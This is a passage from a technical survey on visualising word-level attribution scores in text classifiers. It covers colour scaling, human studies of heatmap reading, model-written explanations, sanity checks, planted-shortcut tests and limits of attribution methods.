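The method needs many samples. With three neighbours per token and 20 answers per version, a 300-token prompt would require 18,020 answers. Testing so many tokens also produces false alarms. If none of the 300 tokens mattered, about 15 would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so an auditor should use a stricter threshold or repeat the test on the highlighted words.

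An important word can get a low score, since replacing "doctor" with "physician" may leave the answers unchanged even if deleting the word would alter them completely. The display also gives each prompt token one score for the whole answer, so it can't show which part of the answer changed or in which direction. Rauba and colleagues illustrate the display with examples but don't compare it with other methods, and it isn't yet clear how often people would use it to find a problem they would miss by simply editing the prompt.

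## Drawing contributions so that readers see what was measured

All of these methods produce a number for each word, word group or sentence. To draw these numbers, a designer has to choose whether to show direction as well as size, how strong a colour each number gets, and which words to leave white. People can misread even an accurate drawing, and several experiments have measured how.

### Signed and absolute values

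A display can be signed, using hue to show the direction of each effect, or absolute, showing only its size. Google's Learning Interpretability Tool, which Tenney and colleagues described under an earlier name, uses a purple scale for methods that give only sizes and a red-to-green scale for methods that also give directions, so users can tell from the colours which kind of score they are seeing.

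The colours have no standard meaning. Red marks a negative contribution in Google's tool but a positive one in shapiq, a Python library for computing interactions. Someone who switches between the two could read a heatmap backwards, so every display needs a legend that names the class, such as "green raises the score for 'positive'". Many colour-blind readers also have trouble telling red from green.

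In a signed display, white should mean zero. If a text's contributions run from −0.5 to 3.0 and the tool spreads its colours evenly between those values, white falls at 1.25, and a word that raised the score by 1.0 gets a colour meant for negative contributions. Inseq users can avoid this by setting the limits of the colour scale equally far from zero, such as −3 and 3.

### Scaling the colours

The tool also has to choose $M$, the size of contribution that gets the strongest colour. A common formula for the colour strength of word $i$, which shapiq uses, is

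$$s_i = \min\left(1,\; \frac{|c_i|}{M}\right)$$

If $M$ is set to the largest contribution in each sentence, one word in every sentence gets full colour, even if it contributed little. This table compares two invented sentences, with contributions in logits.

| Sentence | Word | Contribution | Strength with a separate maximum for each sentence | Strength with one maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
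| "The film lasts two hours" | "film" | 0.02 | 100% | 1% |
| | "hours" | 0.01 | 50% | 0.5% |
| "A superb, moving film" | "superb" | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| | "moving" | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |

In a two-class model, "superb" multiplies the odds of "positive" by about 7.4, while "film" in the first sentence raises them by 2%. If each sentence's contributions are drawn relative to that sentence's own maximum, the two words look the same.

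A separate maximum for each sentence is fine for finding its most influential word, but comparing sentences requires a common scale. SHAP uses the same colour range for texts that are plotted together. One very large contribution can then make everything else almost white. A user can lower $M$ to bring out the weaker words, but every contribution above $M$ then gets full colour, so if $M$ is 2, contributions of 2 and 5 look identical.

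With a fixed range, a word's color doesn't depend on the other texts. DIANNA, another explanation library, uses −1 to 1 by default. This suits probabilities, which can't change by more than 1, but logit contributions often fall outside that range. Whatever the range, printing $M$ beside the text would let readers see when the darkest word contributed only 0.02.

### Leaving small contributions white

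Many displays leave words unhighlighted if their contributions fall below a threshold. Research on reading lends some support to this. *DxHF* (2025), which describes a tool for comparing AI-written texts, cites a study in which people read better with fewer highlighted words.

But a threshold can hide evidence that is spread over many words. If ten words each contribute 0.5 and the threshold is 0.6, none of them is coloured, although together they add 5.0 to the score. A tool can alert readers to this by reporting coverage, which is the total size of the contributions shown divided by the total size of all contributions in the text. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) uses this measure for short written explanations. If five words contribute 2.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, the same threshold colours the first two and gives a coverage of 2.9 / 4.0, or about 73%.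 In the text with ten equal words, coverage would be zero.

### Word pieces and separated groups

If a tool has measured a whole word, it should draw one patch of colour across all the word's pieces. SHAP's text plot can also do this for phrases. In one film review in its documentation, the two tokens of "lovable" share a single value of 2.385. Six tokens, "way many comedies are not" and a comma, share −0.093. The plot shows a group as one chunk if the separate effects within it are small enough compared with the group's interaction, and a SHAP setting controls how small they must be.

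A continuous patch can't mark a group whose words aren't adjacent, such as "superb" at the start of a review and "wonderful" at the end. For such groups, the sentence plot in shapiq accepts a list of connected word pairs and a score for each word. A line between the two words, labelled with their joint effect, would also let the reader distinguish the group's contribution from that of each word. With more than a few groups the lines would cross, so it is probably best to draw them only for a group the reader selects.

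### How people read coloured words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people correctly understand what a heatmap's colours represent. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 sentences from English reviews, with words coloured in various strengths of red. For one random word in each sentence, they answered "How important (1-7) do you think the word … was to the model?", giving 7,500 ratings in total.

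Schuff and colleagues assigned the colours at random, separately for each worker, instead of taking them from a real model. Colour strength therefore had no systematic link to a word's length or meaning. If longer words got higher ratings at the same colour strength, the cause had to be how people read the display.

They analysed the ratings with an ordinal generalised additive mixed model. It assumes that each rating comes from a hidden continuous score $\eta$, which is a sum of separate effects:

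$$\eta = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \cdots + b_p$$

The software fits each $f$ to the data as a smooth curve, so an effect can rise and then fall. The term $b_p$ accounts for a person who gives higher ratings than others overall, and another term accounts for people who react more strongly to colour. Cut points turn the hidden score into a rating. In this study, a score between 3.29 and 5.15 corresponded to a rating of 4. The full model also included effects for pairs of factors.

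Colour strength had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that the rise occurs because longer words have a larger coloured area. Ratings also rose gradually as the session went on, and were lower in longer sentences. Words with strong sentiment got higher ratings, which suggests that people were partly reporting how important they found the words themselves. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why it would matter.

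Workers' ratings also depended on how a word's colour ranked within its sentence, apart from the colour itself. Their comments confirmed that they judged colours relative to one another, and one explained a rating of 3 by saying that the word seemed to be the third darkest. Using the same colour scale for several sentences may therefore not be enough for people to compare them correctly. Some workers also treated very pale words as if they had no colour.

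Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings of sentences from a supposed fact-checking system. In a third study, 60 people gave 9,000 ratings of English reviews. The colours in that study came from integrated gradients on a real sentiment classifier. The table lists the factors that had a statistically significant effect on ratings of ordinary heatmaps.

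| Factor | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour strength | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Place in the session | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the colour in the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes |
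| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

Word length was the only factor that distorted ratings in all three studies, and its effect was small. In the first study, it shifted the hidden score by roughly one unit or less, while colour strength shifted it by more than ten. The cut points between ratings were about two units apart, so a long word might move from a 4 to a 5 if it was already close to the boundary, but people would rarely mistake a pale word for a dark one because of its length. The distortion matters most when a reader compares words with similar contributions.

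### Bar charts and corrected colours

The third study also tested two alternatives to the ordinary heatmap. Each participant saw 50 sentences in each format.

The bar charts had one bar per word in an area separate from the text. All bars had the same width, so longer words did not get more ink, and the effect of word length disappeared. The bars also had a visible top and bottom, which Schuff and colleagues expected to stop people from judging values relative to the rest of the sentence, but the effect of rank remained. The ratings also still drifted over the session.

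The other alternative kept the heatmap but adjusted its colours. The statistical model from the first study predicts which words people will overrate or underrate. The software makes the overrated words paler and the underrated words darker, then repeats the prediction and adjustment many times. Based on estimates from the same model, this removed 84% of the distortion in "I remain unhappy." and all of it in "Horrible service."

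Correcting the colours worked much less well with people. It removed the drift over the session, but replaced the effect of word length with a different one that was just as distorting. Most of the other distortions remained in both formats. Correction can also give different colours to two words with equal contributions, so an auditor who reads values off a legend would get the wrong numbers.

Bars seem the safer choice for comparing contributions within a sentence, because they correct the one distortion that every study found and do not change the measured values.

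### The effect of neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues used the same kind of rating task in their study of neighbouring words. They chose 150 Wikipedia sentences because encyclopedia text contains many fixed phrases. Of the 100 participants in their analysis, 64 saw random colours and 36 saw colours based on SHAP values from a language model. The largest SHAP value in the data was only 0.405, so the researchers rescaled the values to use the full colour range.

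The neighbours had two effects on a word's rating. In assimilation, the rating moves towards the neighbour's colour. If "New" is dark red and "York" is paler, people rate "York" higher than its own colour warrants. The opposite effect, called contrast, moves the rating away from the neighbour's colour, so a pale word seems even less important beside a dark one.

Whether the two words formed a phrase partly determined which effect occurred. Jacovi and colleagues counted a pair as a phrase if the words belonged to the same smallest unit in a parse tree and occurred together unusually often, as "ice hockey" does. They suggest that people process a familiar phrase as a whole, which blends its colours. They suggest that people examine unrelated neighbouring words separately, which sharpens the difference between them.

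The experiment with random colours fits this account fairly well. A neighbour on the left produced assimilation if it was in the same phrase as the rated word and the rated word had a medium colour strength. Neighbours outside the phrase produced contrast, whether they were on the left or the right. A neighbour on the right in the same phrase had no significant effect.

With SHAP values, the effect came from neighbours on the right instead of the left. Within phrases, right neighbours produced assimilation for pale words and contrast for words of medium strength. Left neighbours had no significant effect, whether or not they formed a phrase with the rated word. In both experiments, the effect depended on the neighbour's side, on whether the two words formed a phrase, and on the rated word's own colour. The experiments differed in which side mattered and when assimilation and contrast occurred.

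Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the disagreement arises because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on one another, whereas random values don't. The SHAP experiment was also smaller. Some individual results are fragile. The assimilation effect from left neighbours in a phrase had a p-value of 0.038, which changed to 0.015 and 0.082 in two further analyses that defined phrases differently. There is good evidence that neighbouring colours affect readers, but not enough to predict the direction of the effect for a particular word.

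### What this means for displaying phrases

Colouring "New" and "York" separately encourages readers to blend or contrast two numbers that may mean little on their own. Jacovi and colleagues therefore question whether displays should keep showing contributions word by word. If a tool has measured the joint effect of "not bad", a single mark across both words, labelled with one number, represents that measurement better than two patches of colour.

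However, neither group of researchers tested phrase marking as a remedy, so although it is a reasonable design, there is no direct evidence that people read it more accurately. A five-word phrase covers much more of the page than a single word, and if a larger coloured area makes a word seem more important, it may do the same for a phrase. A thin outline or underline would reduce the area but might be easier to overlook. An experiment could test this by giving random values to phrases of different lengths and asking people to rate each phrase as a whole.

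### Newer comparisons of colour and bars

People may not choose to use bars, even though bars are more accurate. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to sort research articles by type of study, such as systematic review or randomised trial. A transformer suggested a type for each article. Three versions of the display marked words in the abstract according to their attention weights, using background colour, darker text or a bar under each word. A fourth version had no marks. Each expert labelled 200 articles.

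The experts found bars the least helpful. For systematic reviews, they gave background colour an average of 2.58 out of 5 and bars 1.75. For randomised trials, they gave darker text 2.34 and bars 1.62. They also rated background colour lowest for mental demand and effort, and bars highest for frustration. These results conflict with a standard principle of visualisation, that designers should prefer length to colour because people judge length more precisely.

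But the study measured how helpful the marks seemed, not whether the experts read the values correctly. It also had only five participants, so their personal tastes could account for much of the difference. All the marks scored poorly, while the model's stated probability received an average rating above 4. Attention weights are a doubtful measure of contribution no matter how they are drawn.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, avoided doubtful scores by using a classifier that adds up dictionary scores for words, so the display could show exactly what each word contributed. Their 200 participants saw its decisions with a heatmap, a bar chart or no explanation. The heatmaps made the system feel more predictable than the bar charts did, but the format didn't significantly affect how well people could predict its decisions. They point out that the experiment can't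 show whether heatmaps give false confidence or bar charts undermine justified confidence.

Schuff, Adel and Vu suspect that people underestimate values drawn as bars, and recommend filling the rest of each bar's height with a second colour. A contribution of 0.7 would then appear as a column that is 70% one colour and 30% another. They did not test this on text explanations, but earlier research found that it reduces a related error in reading bar charts.

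### Explanations in words

A tool can also describe the contributions in a sentence or two. Feldhus and colleagues compared heatmaps with two kinds of written description, using film reviews and news articles that BERT had classified. The contributions came from integrated gradients.

The first method finds words and short spans with high contributions, joins adjacent ones, and inserts them into a template such as "The words … and … are most important." The second method gives GPT-3.5 the text with a score after each word, as in "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (-0.31) movie (0.15)", and asks for a brief explanation of the prediction.

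Ten people with a background in computational linguistics rated how easy each format was to understand, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Format | Film reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4.35 | 5.02 |
| Template text | 4.67 | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 text | 5.88 | 5.77 |

Participants clearly preferred the GPT-3.5 text, while the templates had no consistent advantage over heatmaps. They liked explanations that summarised the review or linked words to a topic, but rated numerical scores below 3 out of 5 for usefulness.

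The GPT-3.5 texts were popular but not always accurate. For film reviews, GPT-3.5 interpreted negative contributions correctly in only 72.5% of cases. It sometimes treated a negative score as negative sentiment, and wrote that a review was negative because its words had high negative scores. In a news example, it listed "group" and "growth" as important although they had some of the lowest scores. In one film review, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise", which reversed the evidence.

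Feldhus and colleagues also trained another language model to identify BERT's prediction from the description alone. For news articles, it succeeded 92% of the time with template text and 69% with GPT-3.5 text. For film reviews, the figures were 94% and 81%. Template text can't contain invented words or reversed signs, but it is repetitive and leaves out most of the numbers.

Newer models still make some of these mistakes. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested model-written explanations of SHAP values for decisions based on tables of personal data, such as loan applications. Every model stated at least 90% of the applicants' details correctly on every dataset. In 86% of the errors about direction, the model presented a detail that had helped the applicant as a reason for the rejection. For instance, having no checking account sounds bad but counted in the applicant's favour.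 The language models tended to describe how a detail would usually count, much as the crowdworkers let their own opinion of a word affect their ratings. These tests did not use text classifiers, but a model could easily make the same error when explaining the contribution of "bad" in "not bad".

A program can catch many such errors before anyone reads the explanation. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one language model extracts the rank, sign and value that the explanation gives for each feature. The system compares these with the original SHAP table and sends corrections back to the model that wrote the explanation. The check depends on accurate extraction, and it doesn't cover vague statements that imply no rank or sign.

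A drawing can also combine colours with a written explanation. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting fake reviews, most participants disliked word highlighting by itself because it didn't explain why the words mattered. Several suggested combining written explanations with a few selected highlights. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that pairs a heatmap with an explanation written by a model. The model receives the heatmap image and a rule-based summary of the scores, and the tool then checks the explanation against the data.

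For word groups, a sentence template filled in with the measured numbers may be enough. Under a heatmap of "not bad", a tool could print "Removing both words lowers the positive score by 1.0. Removing only 'not' lowers it by 3.0." Two patches of colour can't convey this.

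## Checking the display against the model

If a heatmap shows what a language model relied on, replacing the model with a very different one should change the heatmap. This test is easy to run, and it rules out some methods before anyone interprets their heatmaps.

### A heatmap that needs no model

Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, present a method from the technology company Infosys that is meant to show how generative AI systems prioritise the words of a prompt. It looks up each word's GloVe vector, a fixed list of 50 numbers derived from the words that tend to occur near it, and adds the vectors together. It then takes one word's vector $e_k$ out of the sum $E$ and measures how far the sum turns and how much its length changes:

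$$\frac{1 - \cos(E,\; E - e_k)}{2} \qquad \frac{\big|\,\lVert E \rVert - \lVert E - e_k \rVert\,\big|}{\lVert E \rVert}$$

A third score adds up the size of the word's vector over the 50 dimensions, with extra weight where the word and the sum have opposite signs. The word's importance is the product of the three scores.

The method never runs a language model, so a prompt gets the same heatmap whether the model being explained is GPT-2, BERT or a network with random weights. It also ignores word order, because a sum is the same in any order. "The ending was good, not bad" and "The ending was bad, not good" contain the same words, so each word gets the same score in both.

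Ahmed and colleagues later add a statistical model that predicts a word's importance rank from the three scores and the word's position in the prompt, so word order can now affect the result. But they train this model on the original method's ranks, which ignore position. Anything it learns about position can therefore only reflect coincidences in the training prompts, such as topic words tending to come early. The method also still uses nothing from a language model.

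They acknowledge that GloVe vectors don't capture meaning that depends on context and that the method doesn't model interactions. They report no comparison with any model's output. Their worked example, "The AI system processes natural language effectively", can't have come from the formulas. Five of its seven words have a first score above 0.5, which would require each of them to supply more than 100% of the sum's length in the sum's direction. The seven shares must add up to 100%, and the other two words' scores imply positive shares, so they can't offset the excess.

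The scores might still help a writer find the words that stand out in a prompt. They aren't contributions in the sense used so far, because there is no target score.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared each new heatmap with the original. If the heatmap barely changes, it can't depend on what the network learned. Comparing two good models may prove little, because they can produce the same heatmap by relying on the same words. The researchers also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new data, so their heatmaps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

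Adebayo and colleagues randomized layers of image classifiers to see whether the pictures explaining their outputs would change. Plain gradients changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same picture however many layers were random. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any trained model.

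With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers had random weights, although the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture remains visible in the heatmap. Someone who compared the heatmaps by eye could have concluded that the random weights made no difference.

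The result for integrated gradients doesn't carry over to text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran the same check on a BERT sentiment classifier. The heatmaps stopped resembling the originals as soon as the top layer had random weights, and the typical similarity was close to zero. They suggest this is because embeddings have no visible outline to show through, and because adding up the dimensions of each embedding lets positive and negative values cancel. They examined at most ten sentences, so the evidence is thin, but it is a reason not to reject a text method because of its results on images.

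This check is easy to pass. A program that coloured words at random would pass if it used new random numbers each time. Leave-one-out should also pass with almost any model, because it computes its scores directly from the output. A method such as LIME, which samples its altered texts at random, produces slightly different heatmaps between runs on the same model. The analyst should therefore run it twice on the trained model and check that randomising the weights changes the heatmap by more than the difference between those two runs.

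Failing the check isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the task can distort the comparison between trained and random networks. Guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients in a modified version of the check, on tasks designed to avoid this distortion. Still, anyone who wants to use a failing method for debugging first needs an explanation for the failure, like the one Pham and colleagues found for sampled replacements.

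### Removing the marked words

A heatmap can depend on the model and still mark the wrong words. Two common measures, which DeYoung and colleagues named in 2020, test the marked words by running the model on altered texts. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the marked words are missing. Sufficiency is the fall when only the marked words remain. If $x$ is the full text, $G$ the marked words and $p$ the probability, then

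$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x_{-G}) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(G)$$

Suppose a classifier gives the full text a probability of 0.90, the text without the marked words 0.35, and the marked words alone 0.80. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the marked words. Despite the name, low sufficiency is also good, because it means those words are nearly enough to produce the prediction by themselves.

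The two measures can disagree. In the earlier example of "not bad", the probability of "positive" was 0.731 for the phrase, 0.119 for "bad" alone and 0.378 for "not" alone. A heatmap that marked only "not" would have an excellent-looking comprehensiveness of 0.61, because the prediction depends on "not", but a poor sufficiency of 0.35, because "not" can't produce that prediction without "bad".

Redundant words can make comprehensiveness low even when the marked word is enough for a confident verdict. In the review that contained both "superb" and "wonderful", "superb" is enough on its own, but removing it lowers the probability only from 0.982 to 0.976, so marking only that word would give a comprehensiveness of 0.006. Reporting comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately helps to reveal patterns like this, which averaging them would hide.

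Both measures also improve when a heatmap marks more words. A heatmap that marked every word would have a perfect sufficiency of zero, so for a fair comparison, each method should mark the same number of words. Measuring sufficiency also often leaves the classifier with only two or three words, and classifiers are unreliable on inputs so unlike their training texts.

### Why deletion tests favour methods that delete

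Comprehensiveness is what leave-n-out measures when the target score is probability. Dunn and colleagues select the word groups whose removal changes the output most, so a test that removes those words and scores them higher for a larger change repeats their selection rule. A search over every group of three words would get the highest possible comprehensiveness for three words, provided that the test used the same target score and replacement.

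A method can do poorly on such a test without being wrong if it measures something different from the test. In "not bad", the word "bad" had a positive leave-one-out score but a negative Shapley value. A test that removes every word with a positive score would remove both words for leave-one-out but only "not" for the Shapley values. The result therefore depends on how the test uses the scores.

The bias matters less to a user who wants to know what happens when words are deleted. An editor who wants to know which three words the output depends on should prefer the method that scores best on the deletion test, but someone who wants to know how the network computed the output needs other evidence.

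An analyst can use deletion tests to measure how much the parser misses in a parser-guided search. In a short text, the analyst can test every triple and compare the strongest with the one the guided search found. If the gap is small across a few hundred texts, the guided search is safe to use on short texts of that kind.

The choice of replacement can favour a method too. If both the method and the test use mask tokens, the method gets credit for detecting the model's odd behaviour on mask tokens. Repeating the test with deleted tokens or sampled words would show whether the method's lead depends on using the same replacement as the test.

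Pan, Liang and Yuan and their colleagues also relied heavily on deletion tests in their 2026 comparisons of methods for generated text. These tests may favor DeltaTrace over FlashTrace, because DeltaTrace derives its scores from a second run with prompt tokens replaced, while FlashTrace traces a single run. However, DeltaTrace's advantage is more credible because it also led on the chains of variables, where the relevant tokens were known in advance and the score did not depend on deletion.

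### Planting a shortcut

We usually don't know which words a trained network depends on, so we have nothing to check a heatmap against. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created a known answer by choosing a rule and teaching it to classifiers. They inserted made-up tokens into copies of ordinary training texts and set each copy's label according to its tokens. They then added the copies to the original data, making each dataset 20% larger, and trained a model on the mixture.

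They used three kinds of rule:

- In the single-token rule, the token "#0" means one label and "#1" means the other.
- In the token-in-context rule, "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- In the ordered-pair rule, both tokens are present and their order determines the label.

For the two-token rules, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so the model couldn't use a single special token to predict either class.

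Two checks confirm that the model learned the rule. Models trained on the mixture were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts containing the shortcut. Models trained only on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, no better than guessing, so the ordinary words did not help. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

A faithful method should then rank the planted tokens first. Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of the planted tokens that appear among the top-ranked words. They counted only the top word for a one-token rule and the top two for a two-token rule. This table gives the average precision over short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

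| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

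Gradient length is the length of the gradient vector at each token, without multiplying by the input. It was clearly the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM, while gradient times input was nearly the reverse. A method that works on one kind of network may therefore not work on another. A method that finds a single planted token may also fail when there are two. On long film reviews, gradient times input found every token planted alone in the LSTM but only 35% of the tokens in context.

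A precision near 0.5 on a two-token rule is ambiguous, because a method could be finding one token every time and missing the other. Bastings and colleagues therefore also recorded how far down the ranking a reader would have to go to find both. For the LSTM and ordered pairs in Wikipedia comments, gradient length had a precision of 0.56 and the mean of the gradient's entries had 0.60. But a reader would need to check an average of 13 words when using gradient length and 21 when using the mean.

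#### Settings that changed the result

Small choices in applying a method mattered as much as the choice of method. With the same BERT network and the same gradients, averaging the entries of each gradient vector instead of taking its length reduced precision to between 0.38 and 0.45, because positive and negative entries cancel.

For integrated gradients, the baseline mattered much more than the number of steps. For short reviews with a single planted token, precision on BERT was 0.29 with a baseline of zeros and 0.71 with a baseline of mask tokens. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 changed almost nothing. Using probabilities instead of logits lowered precision with the mask baseline from 0.71 to 0.48. The table shows the mask baseline for BERT and the zero baseline for the LSTM, both with logits.

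For ordered pairs in long reviews, LIME's precision on BERT rose from 0.44 with 100 altered texts to 0.70 with 1,000, but only to 0.71 with 3,000. LIME usually did better when it replaced missing words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT's training data for the classification task contain unknown-word tokens but not mask tokens.

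A BERT user who accepts the default "Saliency" setting in the Interpreto library currently gets gradient times input, which did badly in this test.

#### What planted tokens leave out

Under the planted rules, one or two tokens determine the label, whereas an ordinary review may contain ten words that each contribute a little. Gradient length also has no sign, so even when it is largest for the right token, it can't show which class that token supports. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once and didn't test methods designed for word groups.

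The same procedure could test those methods. The two planted tokens can be up to 50 tokens apart, so they will often fall in different sentences. A search restricted to groups within a parse tree would then never remove them together. Leave-one-out might do well on these rules, because removing either token breaks the rule. A harder test for it would plant two redundant tokens, each enough to determine the label.

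Researchers can also run tests with a known cause on generated text. For example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a model's context, and Pan and colleagues used chains of variables. Both tests are informative only when the model does as expected, so the researchers have to exclude the other answers.

### When methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues show four heatmaps of the same film review for the same BERT classifier. The token "eastwood" has the highest score with gradient length, the lowest with gradient times input and LIME, and a middling score with integrated gradients. A developer who suspects that the classifier associates certain names with a particular label could find evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the heatmap.

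Before choosing between the heatmaps, the developer should check that they explain the same class, use the same target score and treat missing words the same way. The developer should then check whether they measure the same quantity. Gradient length ignores direction, so a word that counts strongly against the predicted class could rank first by gradient length and last by a signed method. This may explain much of the disagreement over "eastwood".

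If the heatmaps still conflict, testing the model directly is better than choosing a heatmap. The developer can replace "Eastwood" with the names of 20 other directors, run the classifier on each version and compare the scores. Doing this for 50 reviews takes about 1,000 runs. If changing the name makes little difference to the scores, the suspicion is probably wrong, even if a heatmap seemed to support it.

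Taking a vote among methods is a poor alternative. In every test Bastings and colleagues ran on BERT, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had exactly the same precision as gradient times input. Counted as two votes, they would have outvoted gradient length, which found the planted tokens almost every time. For the same reason, agreement with another attribution method is weak evidence, and the comparisons with gradients didn't settle the dispute over attention.

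When a question involves too many words to edit by hand, the developer can plant a shortcut of the suspected kind in the training data, find which method and settings reveal it for that type of network, and use them on the real model.

### What the impossibility results cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some questions can't be answered reliably from contributions alone. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

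Two models that each take a single input show the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. As the input increases, Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while Model B's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Any complete method gives the input a contribution of 1 in both models, because both outputs are 1 higher than at the baseline. But a slight increase in the input from 1 would raise A's output and lower B's.

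Bilodeau and colleagues show that neural networks are flexible enough that, for any input and any contribution, two models can have that same contribution and yet behave in any two ways near the input. In the worst case, a user who relies on contributions to tell the two behaviours apart can't do better than guessing. For example, if a rule based on contributions recognises every falling model with a probability of at least 80%, it will also wrongly call some rising model falling with a probability of at least 80%.

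The methods might work better on trained networks than in the worst case, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether each method could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. None of the datasets contained text.

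The contributions can be accurate even though the theorem holds. In both models above, the output did rise by 1 between the baseline and the input, but that number doesn't reliably predict the effect of a different change. Suppose integrated gradients with a mask baseline gives "dull" a large negative contribution. This describes the difference between "dull" and a mask token, and it doesn't guarantee what would happen if the writer changed "dull" to "slow". The proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, but Bilodeau and colleagues state that a similar proof works for inputs with more than a few distinct values, and a word has thousands of alternatives.

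The theorem doesn't cover leave-one-out, which isn't complete, as its scores for "not bad" showed. Leave-one-out tests what happens when a word is missing by removing it and running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend direct testing, in which the user defines the question precisely and then runs the model on enough relevant inputs to answer it. In one of their examples, with ten continuous features, this takes about 20,000 runs. Questions about text are often narrower, as with the 20 directors' names.

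*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that contributions for individual features can fail even on very simple functions if these contain one group of correlated features, and that contributions for groups can succeed on the same functions. This supports measuring "not bad" as a unit, although a tool still has to find the right groups.

### Agreement with human highlights

In many evaluations, people mark the words that justify a label, and researchers then measure how well a heatmap matches the marks. This measures plausibility, which is how reasonable the explanation looks to people. Someone can mark the words that make a review negative without knowing why the classifier labeled it negative.

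With the planted tokens, the model's prediction depends on "#1", which nobody would mark as the reason that a review is positive. A perfectly faithful heatmap would therefore have no overlap with the human highlights, while one that coloured "gripping" and "funny" would match them well but be wrong about the model. With real data, a heatmap that revealed the "dvd" fault in the BERT classifier described earlier would also agree less with human highlights.

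When a heatmap differs from the human highlights, either the heatmap or the model could be at fault, and the measure doesn't show which. As with the phrase ratings that Jin and colleagues used, agreement is more informative when the model is accurate, but it can't identify cases where the model is right for the wrong reason.

Dunn, Inkpen and Andonie addressed evaluation in a 2022 paper and a 2024 book chapter. In the chapter, they argue that ordinary classification accuracy can't measure the quality of a visualisation. They therefore evaluate visualisations of text classifiers with several methods, some automatic and numerical and others based on human judgement. They also want to visualise how models differ in what they have learned, so that people can rank the models.

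Using both human evaluations and planted-shortcut tests makes sense as long as the results stay separate. A heatmap that scores well with people but badly on planted shortcuts is persuasive and wrong, which is worse for an auditor than one that is accurate but hard to read. A combined score would rate the two heatmaps about equally.

Human highlights can also help find faults in a model. A developer can list words that a well-tested method often scores highly but that people rarely mark. Some will be errors in the heatmap. Others will be words like "dvd", which the developer can check by removing them and running the classifier again.

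## What people learn from the displays

A display can match a model closely and still leave its readers no better informed. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to pick something that people should do better with the display than without it. Most studies measure one of four outcomes:

- predicting what the model will output for a text
- editing a text so that the model's output changes
- finding faults in the model
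- making better decisions with the model's help

A display can help people change a model's output without helping them predict it. For example, someone who learns that a spam filter reacts to "free" can get a message past it by deleting the word, but may still be bad at predicting how the filter will classify messages that never contained the word.

In many studies, people report whether they like a display, find it clear or trust it. Their answers measure satisfaction, which matters to anyone who wants people to use their software, but people can be satisfied with a display that taught them nothing.

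### Predicting the model's output

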